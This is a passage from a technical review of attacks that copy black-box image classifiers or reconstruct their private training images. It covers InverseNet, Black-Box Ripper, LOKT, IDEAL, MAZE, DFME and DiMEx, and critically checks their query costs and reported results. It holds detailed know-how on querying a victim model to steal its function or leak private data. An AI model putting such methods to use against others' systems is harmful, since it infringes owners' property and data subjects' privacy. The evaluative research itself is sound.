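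InverseNet describes the decoder as producing only "a single inversed average sample for each class", which is partly consistent with the derivation. However, it treats this sample as an approximation to the victim's training images, whereas the derivation gives an average of the attacker's images.

### If the victim also returns its top score

InverseNet is unclear about whether the decoder receives hard labels or top scores. In its threat model, the API returns the class label without confidence scores. But it also says that truncation in the inversion step keeps the top score, which is possible only if the victim returns one. In an appendix, the victim returns every score, but the decoder still trains on "top-1 results", which could mean labels or scores. Yang and colleagues kept the top score while training their decoder for class inference, then fed it one-hot vectors.

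With the top score, the decoder can tell images in the same class apart. Suppose the three images above, with pixel values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, received scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from the victim. The decoder now receives a different input for each image, such as (0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0) for the first, and can learn to return each image's own pixel value. A one-hot vector would then produce 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the result would resemble the image with the highest score.

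Real datasets contain many images with nearly the same score, and the decoder's best output for each score is the mean of the public images that share it. The attacker has also selected images far from the boundary, whose scores are probably all close to 1. If so, the top score barely separates them, and the decoder's output for a one-hot vector will again be close to the mean of the public images in that class.

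The full list of scores would help more. When Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct a photograph of a face seen from the side, their decoder produced a front view from the 10 or 50 largest scores and a side view from the 100 largest. Information about the pose was evidently spread across the smaller scores, which truncation to one score removes. InverseNet's attacker has to discard these smaller scores even if the victim returns them all, because the final step needs an input for each class and the attacker doesn't know what scores the private images would receive.

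### Public images or private ones

The reconstructed inputs still have some value despite the derivation, because the victim's sorting of the public images carries information about its training data, and with suitable images this can be a lot. In their test of class inference, Yang and colleagues used about 196,000 photographs of celebrities, or about 370 for each of the 530 people the victim could recognise, none of whom appeared in the photographs. The photographs assigned to a person are presumably of people who look like them, so an average of several hundred should resemble that person too. The decoder produced recognisable faces, with features such as beards in the right places.

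The same faces all looked straight ahead, although the victim model's training photographs showed people from various angles. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder had captured what the faces had in common. But they also recommend choosing public photographs that mostly show faces from the front, so the pose could just as well have come from those photographs.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, found a clearer case with handwritten digits. Their victim recognised only the digits 0 to 4, and they trained a decoder of the same kind on images of 5 to 9. Given the victim's scores for a 3, the decoder drew something closer to an 8, because it had trained on 8s but never seen a 3. In a similar experiment, Yang and colleagues judged by eye that their decoder drew unseen digits fairly accurately, so the method can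 reveal something about classes missing from the public data. Both experiments gave the decoder all of the victim's scores. Hard labels would probably give worse results, since a victim that recognises only 0 to 4 is likely to label many 8s as 3s, and the average of those images is an 8.

How much this matters for InverseNet depends on the public dataset. Yang and colleagues compared decoders trained on three types of data: images from the same source as the victim's training data, images of the same general kind, and unrelated images. Reconstruction quality fell in that order. When they trained the decoder for a face classifier on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, the reconstructions were poor even with complete scores. They suspect that the victim couldn't extract meaningful features from such photographs, so its outputs contained little information the decoder could use.

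The attack on the MNIST digit classifier has the easiest conditions of InverseNet's three attacks. The letters come from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, so they have similar handwriting and the same plain background, and an average of O's or Z's will look like a digit. The pixel error is therefore likely to be low even if almost nothing about the private digits has leaked.

For the CIFAR-10 victim, the attacker uses ImageNet, which contains ships, trucks and birds but also many classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, measured how a CIFAR-10 classifier labels these other images. They gave a classifier with 94.9% accuracy images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including shifted, rotated and noisy copies, and counted how many it put in each of its ten classes. Some of the highest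 shares were as follows.

| Victim's class | ImageNet classes and the share of their images assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Airplane | Airliner 94%, wing 92%, warplane 84%, hammerhead shark 74%, alp 60% |
| Frog | Bullfrog 74%, hen of the woods (a fungus) 70% |
| Horse | Sorrel (a chestnut horse) 84%, football helmet 54% |
| Truck | Entertainment centre 96%, forklift 90% |

Entertainment centres ranked above every kind of vehicle in the truck class, perhaps because they are rectangular. An average of such a class would blend trucks with entertainment centres. Selecting images far from the decision boundary, as InverseNet does, may not remove the entertainment centres, because the victim's answers remained stable under shifts, rotations and noise.

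Zhang and colleagues also trained surrogates directly on images selected by these shares. With 5,000 images, the surrogate classified 38.7% of trucks correctly. Also requiring the ImageNet classes chosen for each victim class to be related in meaning raised this to 79.8%, and raised mean accuracy over the ten classes from 63.0% to 72.0%. The unrelated objects had apparently lowered accuracy substantially, even though this attack doesn't average them.

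The German traffic signs are the hardest case because ImageNet has a class for street signs but none for a particular speed limit or warning. The victim has to assign each photograph to one of 43 signs, and most of its answers will be close to arbitrary. This case resembles the failed experiment with faces and CIFAR-10 more than the other two do. It also offers a simple check on the derivation, because several of the victim's classes are speed limits that differ only in the number on the sign. An average of ImageNet photographs could hardly contain a legible 50, so if a reconstructed input contained one, the decoder would have received more information than InverseNet describes.

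### What the reported errors can tell

*InverseNet* shows reconstructed inputs next to original training images, and in all 43 sign classes the reconstructions from high-confidence samples have a higher PSNR than those from random images. It doesn't show the average public image in each class or give its error, and both are needed to tell whether the decoder has recovered private data. If that average matched the private images as well as the reconstructed input did, the decoder would have added nothing.

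The pattern of the errors is still informative. If a class's private images have the mean $\mu$ and the variance $V$ at some pixel, a reconstructed value $g$ has the average squared error

$$(\mu - g)^2 + V$$

The attacker can reduce only the first term. If three private images have the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, then $\mu$ is 0.5 and $V$ is about 0.107. Moving $g$ from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the error by 9%, from about 0.117 to 0.107. Photographs of ships vary widely at every pixel, so $V$ should dominate in CIFAR-10 and better selection should hardly change the error. This fits the 1% difference between high-confidence and random images on that victim. Handwritten digits vary less within a class, so a closer match between letters and digits can make a larger difference, as it did in the experiments.

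The derivation explains the effect of adding more images less well. An average over several hundred images barely changes when the attacker adds more, so the error should soon level off. On CIFAR-10 the error with high-confidence samples fell by less than 1% between 5,000 and 30,000 queries. On MNIST it fell by 8% between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, and by only about 1% more by 30,000. But with randomly chosen letters it fell by 13% over the whole range, which is more than the derivation predicts for an average of 500 letters per digit. The victim may have assigned very few letters to some digits, or the decoder may have needed the extra images to train properly.

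These comparisons are consistent with the class-mean account without proving it.

Results from similar attacks are also a reason for caution. Fang and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2026, conclude that attacks with an inversion model work well only on shallow networks and greyscale images. Later versions recovered colour images by giving the decoder more information, either explanations of the victim's predictions or enlarged versions of the small scores that distinguish images of the same class. Hard labels include neither explanations nor scores. InverseNet's victims are fairly shallow, but two of the three classify colour images.

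### Augmentation and relabelling

One reconstructed input per class is far too few to retrain a surrogate, so InverseNet creates variations in two ways. It changes the decoder's input, for example to (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0), and it alters copies of the reconstructed inputs by cropping, scaling, rotating, shearing or blurring them, or by adding random noise. InverseNet reserves a tenth of the query budget for these images. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore allows 1,000 images, or 100 per class for a victim with ten classes and about 23 per class for the traffic signs.

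The effect of replacing 1 with 0.9 depends on how the decoder was trained. If it was trained on the victim's top scores, the new output should resemble the public images that the victim classified a little less confidently. If it was trained only on hard labels, it has never had 0.9 as an input, so the output will probably be a slightly distorted copy of the same average.

Cropping, rotation and noise can be applied to any image, and they can teach the surrogate to ignore small changes in position or quality. But they can't add a new kind of object, so rotating an average of many ships does not produce a tanker or a sailing boat. Blurring is a particularly odd choice because an averaged image is already blurry.

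The attacker sends these images to the victim and trains the surrogate on the victim's labels rather than the images' intended classes. This uses queries, but it protects the surrogate from false labels, because the reconstruction may have failed or a rotation may have turned a 6 into a 9 or a left arrow into a right one.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often such failures occur by training a separate classifier on the private data and counting the reconstructed images that it assigned to the right class. For the decoder of Yang and colleagues, it assigned 72.5% correctly on MNIST and 12.4% on a set of 100 faces, although the decoder received complete scores and trained on images of the same general kind. At the MNIST rate, an attacker who used the intended classes as labels would mislabel about 275 of every 1,000 images in the surrogate's training data. If the attacker uses the victim's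 labels instead, an intended 3 that looks like an 8 is still a correct training example, because its label matches how the victim classifies that image.

Relabelling still leaves two problems. If the victim classifies most of the intended 3s as 8s, the surrogate gets extra examples of 8 and few of 3. The labelled images are also blurred averages, which ordinary users never send. Shafran and colleagues' experiments suggest that what an attacker learns from a victim's outputs on unusual inputs may not carry over to the inputs used to evaluate the surrogate.

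### Retraining

In the last step, the attacker continues training the first surrogate on the reconstructed inputs and the victim's labels for them. InverseNet doesn't say whether the training set also includes the public images the victim labelled earlier. This could matter a lot, because a network trained only on new examples tends to lose some of what it learned from the old ones. A surrogate trained last on only 1,000 variations of ten blurred images could get worse at classifying photographs. ActiveThief avoids this problem by retraining from scratch on everything the victim has labelled.

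The high-confidence samples use 45% of the query budget, and as InverseNet describes the attack, the attacker uses their labels only to train the decoder. If the class-mean account is right, the attacker is querying thousands of photographs only to average them into a few images. The attacker could also train the surrogate directly on those photographs without making more queries. If the attacker did this in InverseNet's experiments, some of the surrogate's improvement would come from the photographs rather than the reconstructed inputs, and in InverseNet's own tests, changing the number of queries used on those inputs had little effect.

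### Blur and lost class features

Averaging works best when the images line up. For example, if one two-pixel image has a bright object on the left, (1, 0), and another has it on the right, (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), an even grey with no object. Yang and colleagues cropped their photographs to the face, which aligned the eyes and mouths, and digit datasets also centre each digit. ImageNet's ships and birds appear at any size and position, so their averages will mostly show the typical background, such as blue above and grey below.

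Blur does the most harm to the details that separate one class from another. Zhou and colleagues explain this in terms of variance. Squared error adds up over all pixels, so a decoder with limited capacity reduces it most by matching the parts of an image that vary most, such as the background, hair or lighting. The features that determine the class often vary less. For example, a 3 differs from an 8 by a few strokes on the left side, and getting those strokes wrong adds little to the total error. Zhou and colleagues assume that an unmatched pixel adds twice its variance to the error. If the decoder returned the mean, that pixel would add only its variance, but matching the high-variance pixels would still reduce the error most.

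Their remedy adds a penalty when a copy of the victim assigns the reconstructed image to the wrong class. In a second version, they also train the decoder on adversarial examples and the victim's labels for them, which makes the decoder more sensitive to the features that determine the class. The following results all use the same penalty weight.

| Decoder training | MNIST: pixel error | MNIST: right class | Faces: pixel error | Faces: right class |
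|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.882 | 72.5% | 0.203 | 12.4% |
| With penalty | 0.882 | 89.2% | 0.209 | 20.2% |
| With penalty and adversarial examples | 0.887 | 94.0% | 0.227 | 30.4% |

On MNIST, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified images by almost 17 percentage points without changing the pixel error. On faces, it made the images easier to classify but increased their pixel error. These results support the doubt about judging reconstructions by pixel error or PSNR, as InverseNet does.

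An attacker who uses InverseNet already has a surrogate and could add the penalty without extra queries, but whether this would improve extraction is uncertain. The penalty favours images that the surrogate already assigns to the intended class, so the victim's label is useful mainly when it differs from that class. In those cases, the reconstruction has failed to produce a typical image of the class.

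### Missing classes and repeated images

If the victim assigns none of the public images to some class, the decoder can't reconstruct that class. Each class has its own entry in the decoder's input, and the first layer multiplies that entry by a set of weights. If the entry is always 0, the training images never change those weights, so they keep their random initial values. Given a one-hot vector for the missing class, the decoder uses these random weights, and its output is arbitrary. With hard labels, the attacker may not know that the class exists. Yang and colleagues found all 530 of the victim's classes by collecting the distinct labels it returned, but they had almost 200,000 photographs of faces.

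A narrow public dataset is more likely to leave some classes with few or no examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate for their CIFAR-10 victim on 5,000 photographs of flowers, it classified 72.7% of airplanes correctly but no automobiles, horses or trucks. The victim had presumably assigned few or no flowers to those three classes. Inversion could not have fixed this, because the decoder would have trained on the same labels. ImageNet is much more varied, but the traffic-sign victim needs examples for 43 classes, and none of the photographs were chosen with signs in mind.

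Even a successful decoder gives the surrogate little variety within a class. Even if the victim's training set contains thousands of different dogs, the reconstructed inputs are only crops and rotations of one average dog. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that existing model inversion methods usually produce very similar images, which limits their value for training another model. Later attacks replace the decoder with an image generator, which can produce many sharp, varied images of the same class.

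## Reconstructing inputs with an image generator

An image generator turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Different codes produce different images, and the set of all possible codes is called the latent space. An attacker who can find codes whose images the victim classifier labels "ship" can collect as many different ship images as the query budget allows, and none of them has to be an average of the class.

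Attacks of this type differ mainly in the images they look for. Some look for images that the victim classifies with high confidence, which is model inversion in the sense used so far. Others look for images on which the surrogate and the victim disagree, or that the victim classifies with low confidence.

### An evolutionary search for confident images

*Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) searches a generator's latent space with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes altered copies of them. The attacker first trains the generator on public images that share no classes with the victim's training data. Bărbălău and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into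 codes and rebuild them. The generator stays fixed for the rest of the attack, so the attacker can also use one that someone else has trained.

To make a training image for the surrogate, the attacker picks a class at random and looks for the code $v$ that minimises

$$V(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_i(G(v)) - y_i\big)^2$$

Here $G(v)$ is the generated image, $f_i$ is the victim's score for class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker wants the first. An image with scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a value of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, while one with scores of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) has a value of about 0.015.

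The search begins with 30 random codes. The attacker generates their images, sends them to the victim and keeps the ten codes with the lowest values, called the elite. The attacker then replaces the other twenty with copies of elite codes, each altered with random noise, and starts the next round. The search ends when the best value falls below 0.02, or after ten rounds. With ten classes, an image reaches that threshold at a score of about 0.87 if the other nine classes share the remainder equally, and at 0.90 if one of them takes all of it. The attacker trains the surrogate on the best image from each search and the victim's scores for it.

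The search does not use the surrogate. This avoids a weakness of InverseNet, which selects images using a first surrogate that may be poor, but it requires queries at every step.

The method depends on confidence scores. If the victim returns only hard labels, $V$ is 0 for an image with the right label and 2 for any other image, so the attacker cannot tell which of the other images are closest to getting the right label. The search then amounts to generating images at random until one gets it.

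### The query cost of a search

Bărbălău and colleagues set out to maximise the surrogate's accuracy regardless of the number of queries, and they don't report a total. The settings do give a range for each image. The first 30 codes take 30 queries. If the attacker stores the scores of the elite, each later round takes 20 more, so a full search costs

$$30 + 10 \times 20 = 230$$

queries. An attacker who scored the elite again in every round would need 330.

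A budget of 10,000 queries therefore yields only 43 finished images in the worst case, or about four per class for a victim with ten classes. In the best case, where one of the first 30 images always passes the threshold, it yields 333. Bărbălău and colleagues train the surrogate on batches of 64 images, and each batch takes between 1,920 and 14,720 queries. InverseNet's largest budget of 30,000 queries might cover only two batches.

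A full search yields 230 labelled images, but the attacker trains the surrogate on only one of them. Training on all of them would need no further queries. The rejected images include many that the victim classified with low confidence, and the work on active learning suggests that such images are useful. Bărbălău and colleagues list reducing the number of queries as future work.

### Accuracy with and without the search

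To measure what the search contributes, Bărbălău and colleagues also trained surrogates on random images from the same generators. One victim classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the generators used against it were trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. The other victim recognised ten species of monkey, and the generators used against it were trained on either celebrity portraits or photographs of cats and dogs. The table gives accuracy and includes Knockoff Nets, which sends the public images themselves, for comparison.

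| Victim and generator | Knockoff Nets | Generator, no search | Generator with search | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, GAN | 82.9% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Clothing, VAE | 82.9% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 94.2% |
| Monkeys, GAN trained on portraits | 54.7% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Monkeys, GAN trained on cats and dogs | not tested | 65.0% | 71.6% | 77.4% |

The search raised accuracy in all four cases, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. It helped least with the GAN on clothing, where random generated images already did well. Switching from real photographs to generated ones gained 4.7 points there, and the search added 2.4. With portraits, the search accounted for 12.1 of the 14.7 points gained. A random face is probably a poor example of any monkey, so the search has more room to improve it.

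These gains overstate the value of the search to an attacker who pays for queries. Training the surrogate took one query per image without the search and between 30 and 230 with it. A fairer test would give both attackers the same number of queries, and random generation might then do as well or better. The results in the table also come from single runs. Bărbălău and colleagues justify this by noting that the standard deviation over five runs on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.3 points.

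The CIFAR-10 experiments varied the public dataset instead. The attacker had photographs from 90, 40, 10 or 6 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, and none of the chosen classes appeared in CIFAR-10. As the number of classes fell from 90 to 6, the accuracy of Knockoff Nets dropped from 74.5% to 36.4%, while Black-Box Ripper's dropped only from 79.0% to 69.9%. Bărbălău and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the search, but they didn't run the generator without it on CIFAR-10, so the generator may explain part of the difference.

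### Confident answers to images of the wrong thing

An image can score highly for a class without looking like it. In one search by Bărbălău and colleagues, which started from a generated cat and targeted the common squirrel monkey, the result was a cat among leaves and branches. The victim classified it as a squirrel monkey with a score of 99.37%. The training photographs of that species often show it in trees. Another search started from a dog and targeted the bald uakari, a monkey with orange fur and a red face. The dog's snout became a red stain, and the victim gave the image a score of 99.98%, although Bărbălău and colleagues concede that it doesn't really resemble a monkey. They relate this to earlier evidence that image classifiers rely heavily on texture.

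These images mostly fail as a privacy attack because they reveal a colour and a background but no monkey. They may still be useful for extraction, because the victim's scores for them are valid training data whatever the images look like. How well the surrogate classifies real monkeys depends on whether those monkeys share the images' colours and textures, and the accuracy figures suggest that they often do. InverseNet used inversion to get images that resemble the training data, but here the surrogate improved by training on images that lacked that resemblance.

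### Building the surrogate before inverting it

Black-Box Ripper inverts the victim, then trains the surrogate. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order in LOKT, a privacy attack on face classifiers that return only hard labels. The attacker builds a surrogate from the labels, then runs a white-box inversion method on it.

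The attacker trains a GAN on public photographs of faces, which need not show the people the victim recognises. The generator takes a random code and the name of a class. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated ones and to predict the label the victim gives each generated face. The generator learns to make faces that the discriminator assigns to the intended person. After training, the attacker can use the discriminator as the surrogate, or have the victim label another 500,000 generated faces and train one or more separate surrogates on them.

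A simpler approach is to label the public photographs with the victim and train a surrogate on those, as InverseNet does at the start. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the same network architecture and inversion method. Like Zhou and colleagues, they scored each attack by the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person. The simple surrogate reached 5.9%, or 9.6% after the attacker balanced the classes with altered copies of photographs, while the GAN's surrogate reached 42.1%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the simple surrogate's low score to imbalance in the public labels. Some people have very few lookalikes among the public faces, so the surrogate learns little about them. Any attack that ranks or inverts images with a surrogate trained on public data could have the same problem.

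A surrogate trained only on labels can still pick out the faces that are most typical of a person according to the victim's scores. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to neural networks learning simple, common patterns first. The surrogate quickly comes to give high scores to faces that fit the pattern for a person, and the victim, which learned in the same way, tends to score the same faces highly. Their measurements support this explanation, since few of the faces that the surrogate scored highly had low scores from the victim.

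LOKT, using a stronger inversion method and an ensemble of three surrogates, recovered the right person in 93.9% of cases for one victim trained on 1,000 celebrities. BREPMI, an earlier label-only attack that searches the latent space by querying the victim directly, reached 73.9%. LOKT used 12.66 million queries and BREPMI about 18 million. Even the version of LOKT with fewer queries, 12.16 million, used around 400 times InverseNet's largest budget, so its success is weak evidence of how well a surrogate built from a few thousand labels can be inverted.

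### Feeding reconstructions back into extraction

Nguyen and colleagues stop once they have the faces, which are the goal of a privacy attack, and don't send the final reconstructions to the victim or retrain a surrogate on them. But their GAN training contains a similar loop, because the surrogate learns from the victim's labels for faces that the generator made to represent particular people.

Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, come closest to closing the loop with extraction as the goal. Their attacker has no real images and sees only hard labels. In each round, the attacker trains a new generator to make images that the current surrogate assigns confidently to randomly chosen classes. The victim labels a batch of these images, the surrogate trains on the labels, and the next round starts with a fresh generator. The generator's loss for a batch is

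$$L_G = \text{CE}\big(\hat f(G(z)),\, y\big) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

where $\text{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's scores and the intended classes $y$, and $\bar p_k$ is the surrogate's average score for class $k$ over the batch. The first term is white-box inversion of the surrogate. The second is lowest when all the averages are equal, so it keeps the generator from making one class over and over. Because the generator learns from the surrogate alone, its training uses no queries.

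As with Zhou and colleagues' penalty, the victim's labels help mainly when they differ from the surrogate's predictions. That should happen often early in the attack, when the surrogate has learned very little, and less often as it improves. Zhang and colleagues warn that a generator trained for too long fits the surrogate's quirks, and they stop after five steps.

They report that the extracted model reached 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, compared with 93.9% for the victim. Without the confidence term, accuracy fell to 10.7%, about the same as random guessing. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inversion, because without the term the generator is trained only to produce balanced classes.

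*CaBaGe* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that IDEAL's stated query budget is also wrong, because its published code sends the victim many altered copies of each image but counts them as one query. The true number of queries is twice the stated number on most datasets and 162 times on CIFAR-10, or 40.5 million instead of 250,000. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the extra copies and ran the attack with a true 250,000 queries, accuracy on the same type of victim was 20.4%, down from 68.8%. They were promoting a rival attack and ran IDEAL with a single random seed, but the drop is too large to explain by chance. On MNIST, where the stated budget was 25,000, the corrected attack reached 86.4% against one victim but only 14.0% against another.

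Researchers other than Gong and colleagues have also used images very similar to inverted ones in extraction attacks, but the best-known result is much smaller when the queries are counted correctly.

### Generators trained to find disagreement

Another group of attacks gives up on typical images altogether. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, train a generator to make images on which the surrogate and the victim give different answers. Their attackers have no real images, and they see the victim's confidence scores. Truong and colleagues call their attack DFME. In both, generator and surrogate play a game with opposite goals:

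$$\min_{\hat f}\, \max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[L\big(f(G(z)),\, \hat f(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

The generator searches for images with a large mismatch $L$ between the two models. The surrogate then learns the victim's outputs for those images, which removes the mismatch, so the generator has to find different ones. The images only need to expose errors in the surrogate, so they don't have to look like anything recognizable.

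Training the generator requires the gradient of $L$ with respect to each image, and part of that gradient runs through the victim. Both attacks estimate it by sending the victim slightly altered copies:

$$\hat\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), each $u_i$ is a random direction, and $\epsilon$ is a step of 0.001. If a small step in some direction increases the mismatch, the estimate points that way. More directions give a better estimate but require more queries. The method mostly fails with hard labels, because a step of 0.001 almost never changes the victim's label.

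These estimates account for much of the cost. If a round has $N_G$ updates of the generator and $N_C$ of the surrogate, with $B$ images in each, it takes

$$B\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. MAZE uses $B = 128$, $N_G = 1$, $N_C = 5$ and $m = 10$, which comes to 2,048 queries per round, and only 640 of them directly train the surrogate. Truong and colleagues found that a single direction was enough, which raises the surrogate's share from 31% to 71%. With $B = 256$, a round of DFME takes 1,792 queries.

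The attacks need thousands of rounds. Truong and colleagues set a budget of 2 million queries for SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10. Their surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy on SVHN, against 96.2% for the victim, and 88.1% on CIFAR-10, against 95.5%. Kariyappa and colleagues report that their attack, MAZE, reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with its default budget of 30 million queries, against 92.3% for their victim. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this result, and their version of MAZE reached only 45.6% with 20 million queries. The failure may lie with their reimplementation, which they wrote from the description because Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. The two groups also used different victims, surrogates and budgets.

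The SVHN result is less impressive than it looks, because house numbers are apparently so easy that almost any queries will work. Truong and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on the victim's answers to random noise reached over 84% accuracy on SVHN. In the experiments of Pal and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 surrogate learned nothing from noise.

Ordinary photographs can also work about as well as the generator. Kariyappa and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with MAZE, which generates its queries, and with Knockoff Nets, using the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images of animals and vehicles. The copy trained on photographs reached 89.9% accuracy and the copy trained with MAZE reached 88.3%, although MAZE was allowed 600 times as many queries. This result counts against the view that queries must resemble the victim's training data. It also suggests that the German traffic signs,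 which looked like the hardest case for InverseNet's decoder, may not be hard for an attacker who sends varied photographs and receives full scores.

In other tests, resemblance to the victim's training data still helps. Truong and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 victim with three public datasets. The surrogate reached 93.5% with CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same larger collection, but at most 66.6% with house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 100 of the victim's training images and trained the generator both to imitate them and to find inputs on which the surrogate and victim disagree. The attack then needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

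Later versions can work with labels alone, but they need many queries. In CaBaGE, Rosenthal and colleagues train two surrogates and look for images on which the two disagree, which removes the need for gradients from the victim. They use eight generators to keep the images varied, and the attacker sends equal numbers from each predicted class where possible. The attacker doesn't need to know the number of classes in advance, because the surrogates gain an output whenever the victim returns a new label. On CIFAR-10, CaBaGE reached 89.3% with 8 million hard-label queries and 26.0% with 250,000.

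### Generators that already know what things look like

The generators trained during an attack start from random weights, so their first images are noise and the first queries are largely wasted. Two recent attacks avoid this by using diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Anyone can download some diffusion models that companies and researchers have already trained on very large collections of captioned pictures.

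In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows what the victim's classes mean and prompts a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion for realistic pictures of each. For a CIFAR-10 victim, they generated 250 images per class and discarded those that the victim didn't assign to the intended class. They then added increasing amounts of random noise to images that passed, keeping the noisy copies until the victim's label changed, which yielded another 6,000 images per class. Finally, they removed images whose scores were unusual for their class.

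The surrogate agreed with the victim on 83.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. A surrogate with the victim's architecture and training data reached 89.4%, so the generated images came within six points of the best an attacker could hope for. In a separate comparison, adding the noisy copies raised agreement from 68.0% to 80.7%. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to greater variety, but the copies also multiply the number of labelled images by 25, and the researchers didn't test whether 6,000 more prompted images per class would have done better.

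They don't state a query budget. The final set for CIFAR-10 has about 62,500 images before the last filter, which runs every image through the victim, so the attack needs at least that many queries. This is far fewer than DFME's 20 million, but the two attacks are hardly comparable, because this attacker knows the class names (for example, that class 3 is "cat") and DFME's doesn't. InverseNet's attacker doesn't know the names either, and to use this method would need to guess them from the public images that the victim assigns to each class.

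The approach should work best on subjects that are well covered by the generator's training data. Ye and colleagues tried to test it on unseen data by collecting frames from videos of cats, dogs and birds, and found 88.3% agreement. Even if those frames were new to the generator, its training data already included these animals. A victim that sorts defects in a factory's own parts would be a harder test. Agreement on pictures of possible skin cancers was 89.2%, which is more encouraging for the attacker, although that victim had only two classes.

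Ye and colleagues also train an inversion model on the generated images and the victim's scores for them, but they treat inversion as a separate attack and don't use its output for extraction. To extract the model, the attacker gets images of each class from prompts, without inversion, and uses the victim's answers only to filter and label them.

DiMEx, by Thesia and Suthar, makes more use of the victim's answers. It searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion, where a code has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. That is too many to search directly with few queries, so the attacker searches a space with far fewer dimensions and uses a fixed random matrix to convert each point into a full code. A statistical model predicts which points are worth trying next and improves with each answer. The quantity to maximise is the entropy of the victim's scores:

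$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\log f_i(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has a score of 1, and greatest when all classes have equal scores. DiMEx and Black-Box Ripper therefore select opposite kinds of images. With two classes, scores of (0.5, 0.5) have an entropy of 0.69 and scores of (0.99, 0.01) only 0.06, so DiMEx would select the first image and Black-Box Ripper the second. DiMEx also samples codes near that of each uncertain image, so that the surrogate learns how the victim's outputs change across the decision boundary.

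Thesia and Suthar report that a surrogate trained on confidence scores reached 58.3% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 queries, compared with 41.2% for Knockoff Nets. After 100,000 queries, the figures were 88.5% and 83.5%. The advantage is greatest at the start, as one would expect if a trained generator saves the attacker from wasting queries on noise. But the experiments don't show whether choosing uncertain images worked better than choosing confident or random ones from the same generator, so the gain could come from Stable Diffusion alone.

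The hard-label results are harder to interpret. Thesia and Suthar say that their victim returns only the top class, and report 41.5% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 queries. But a hard label is equivalent to a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so the entropy is zero for every image and can't guide the search. Either the search used scores and only the surrogate's training used labels, or the search had no effect and DiMEx was sending more or less random images.

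### The DFME figure in the DiMEx comparison

Thesia and Suthar also report that DFME reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 hard-label queries, slightly more than DiMEx's 83.1%. DFME's score is very hard to reconcile with the other measurements of it on that dataset.

| Source | Victim's answers | Queries | Result for DFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesia and Suthar | Labels | 100,000 | 85.2% agreement |
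| Truong and colleagues | Scores | About 10 million | 85% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues (IDEAL) | Scores | 250,000 | 51.3% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues (IDEAL) | Labels | 250,000 | 37.9% accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues (IDEAL) | Labels | 10 million | 57.9% accuracy |

Truong and colleagues needed at least 10.02 million queries to reach 85% accuracy for every number of gradient directions they tried. This is a hundred times the query budget in the DiMEx comparison, even though they had the advantage of full scores.

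The difference between agreement and accuracy cannot explain the gap, since agreement can exceed the surrogate's accuracy by no more than the victim's error rate. Zhang and colleagues' victim misclassified 6.15% of images, so their surrogate with 37.9% accuracy agreed with the victim on at most 44.1%, after two and a half times as many queries. Zhang and colleagues had a reason to make DFME look weak, since it was their main competitor. But Rosenthal and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop a newer disagreement attack called DisGUIDE, found that it reached only 18.1% accuracy with 250,000 hard-label queries.

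DFME's own settings raise the same doubt. Its generator starts from random weights and gets one update per round of 1,792 queries. That allows about 56 updates with 100,000 queries, compared with about 11,000 with the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used. After 2,000 queries, where Thesia and Suthar report 25.1% agreement for DFME, the generator would have had a single update.

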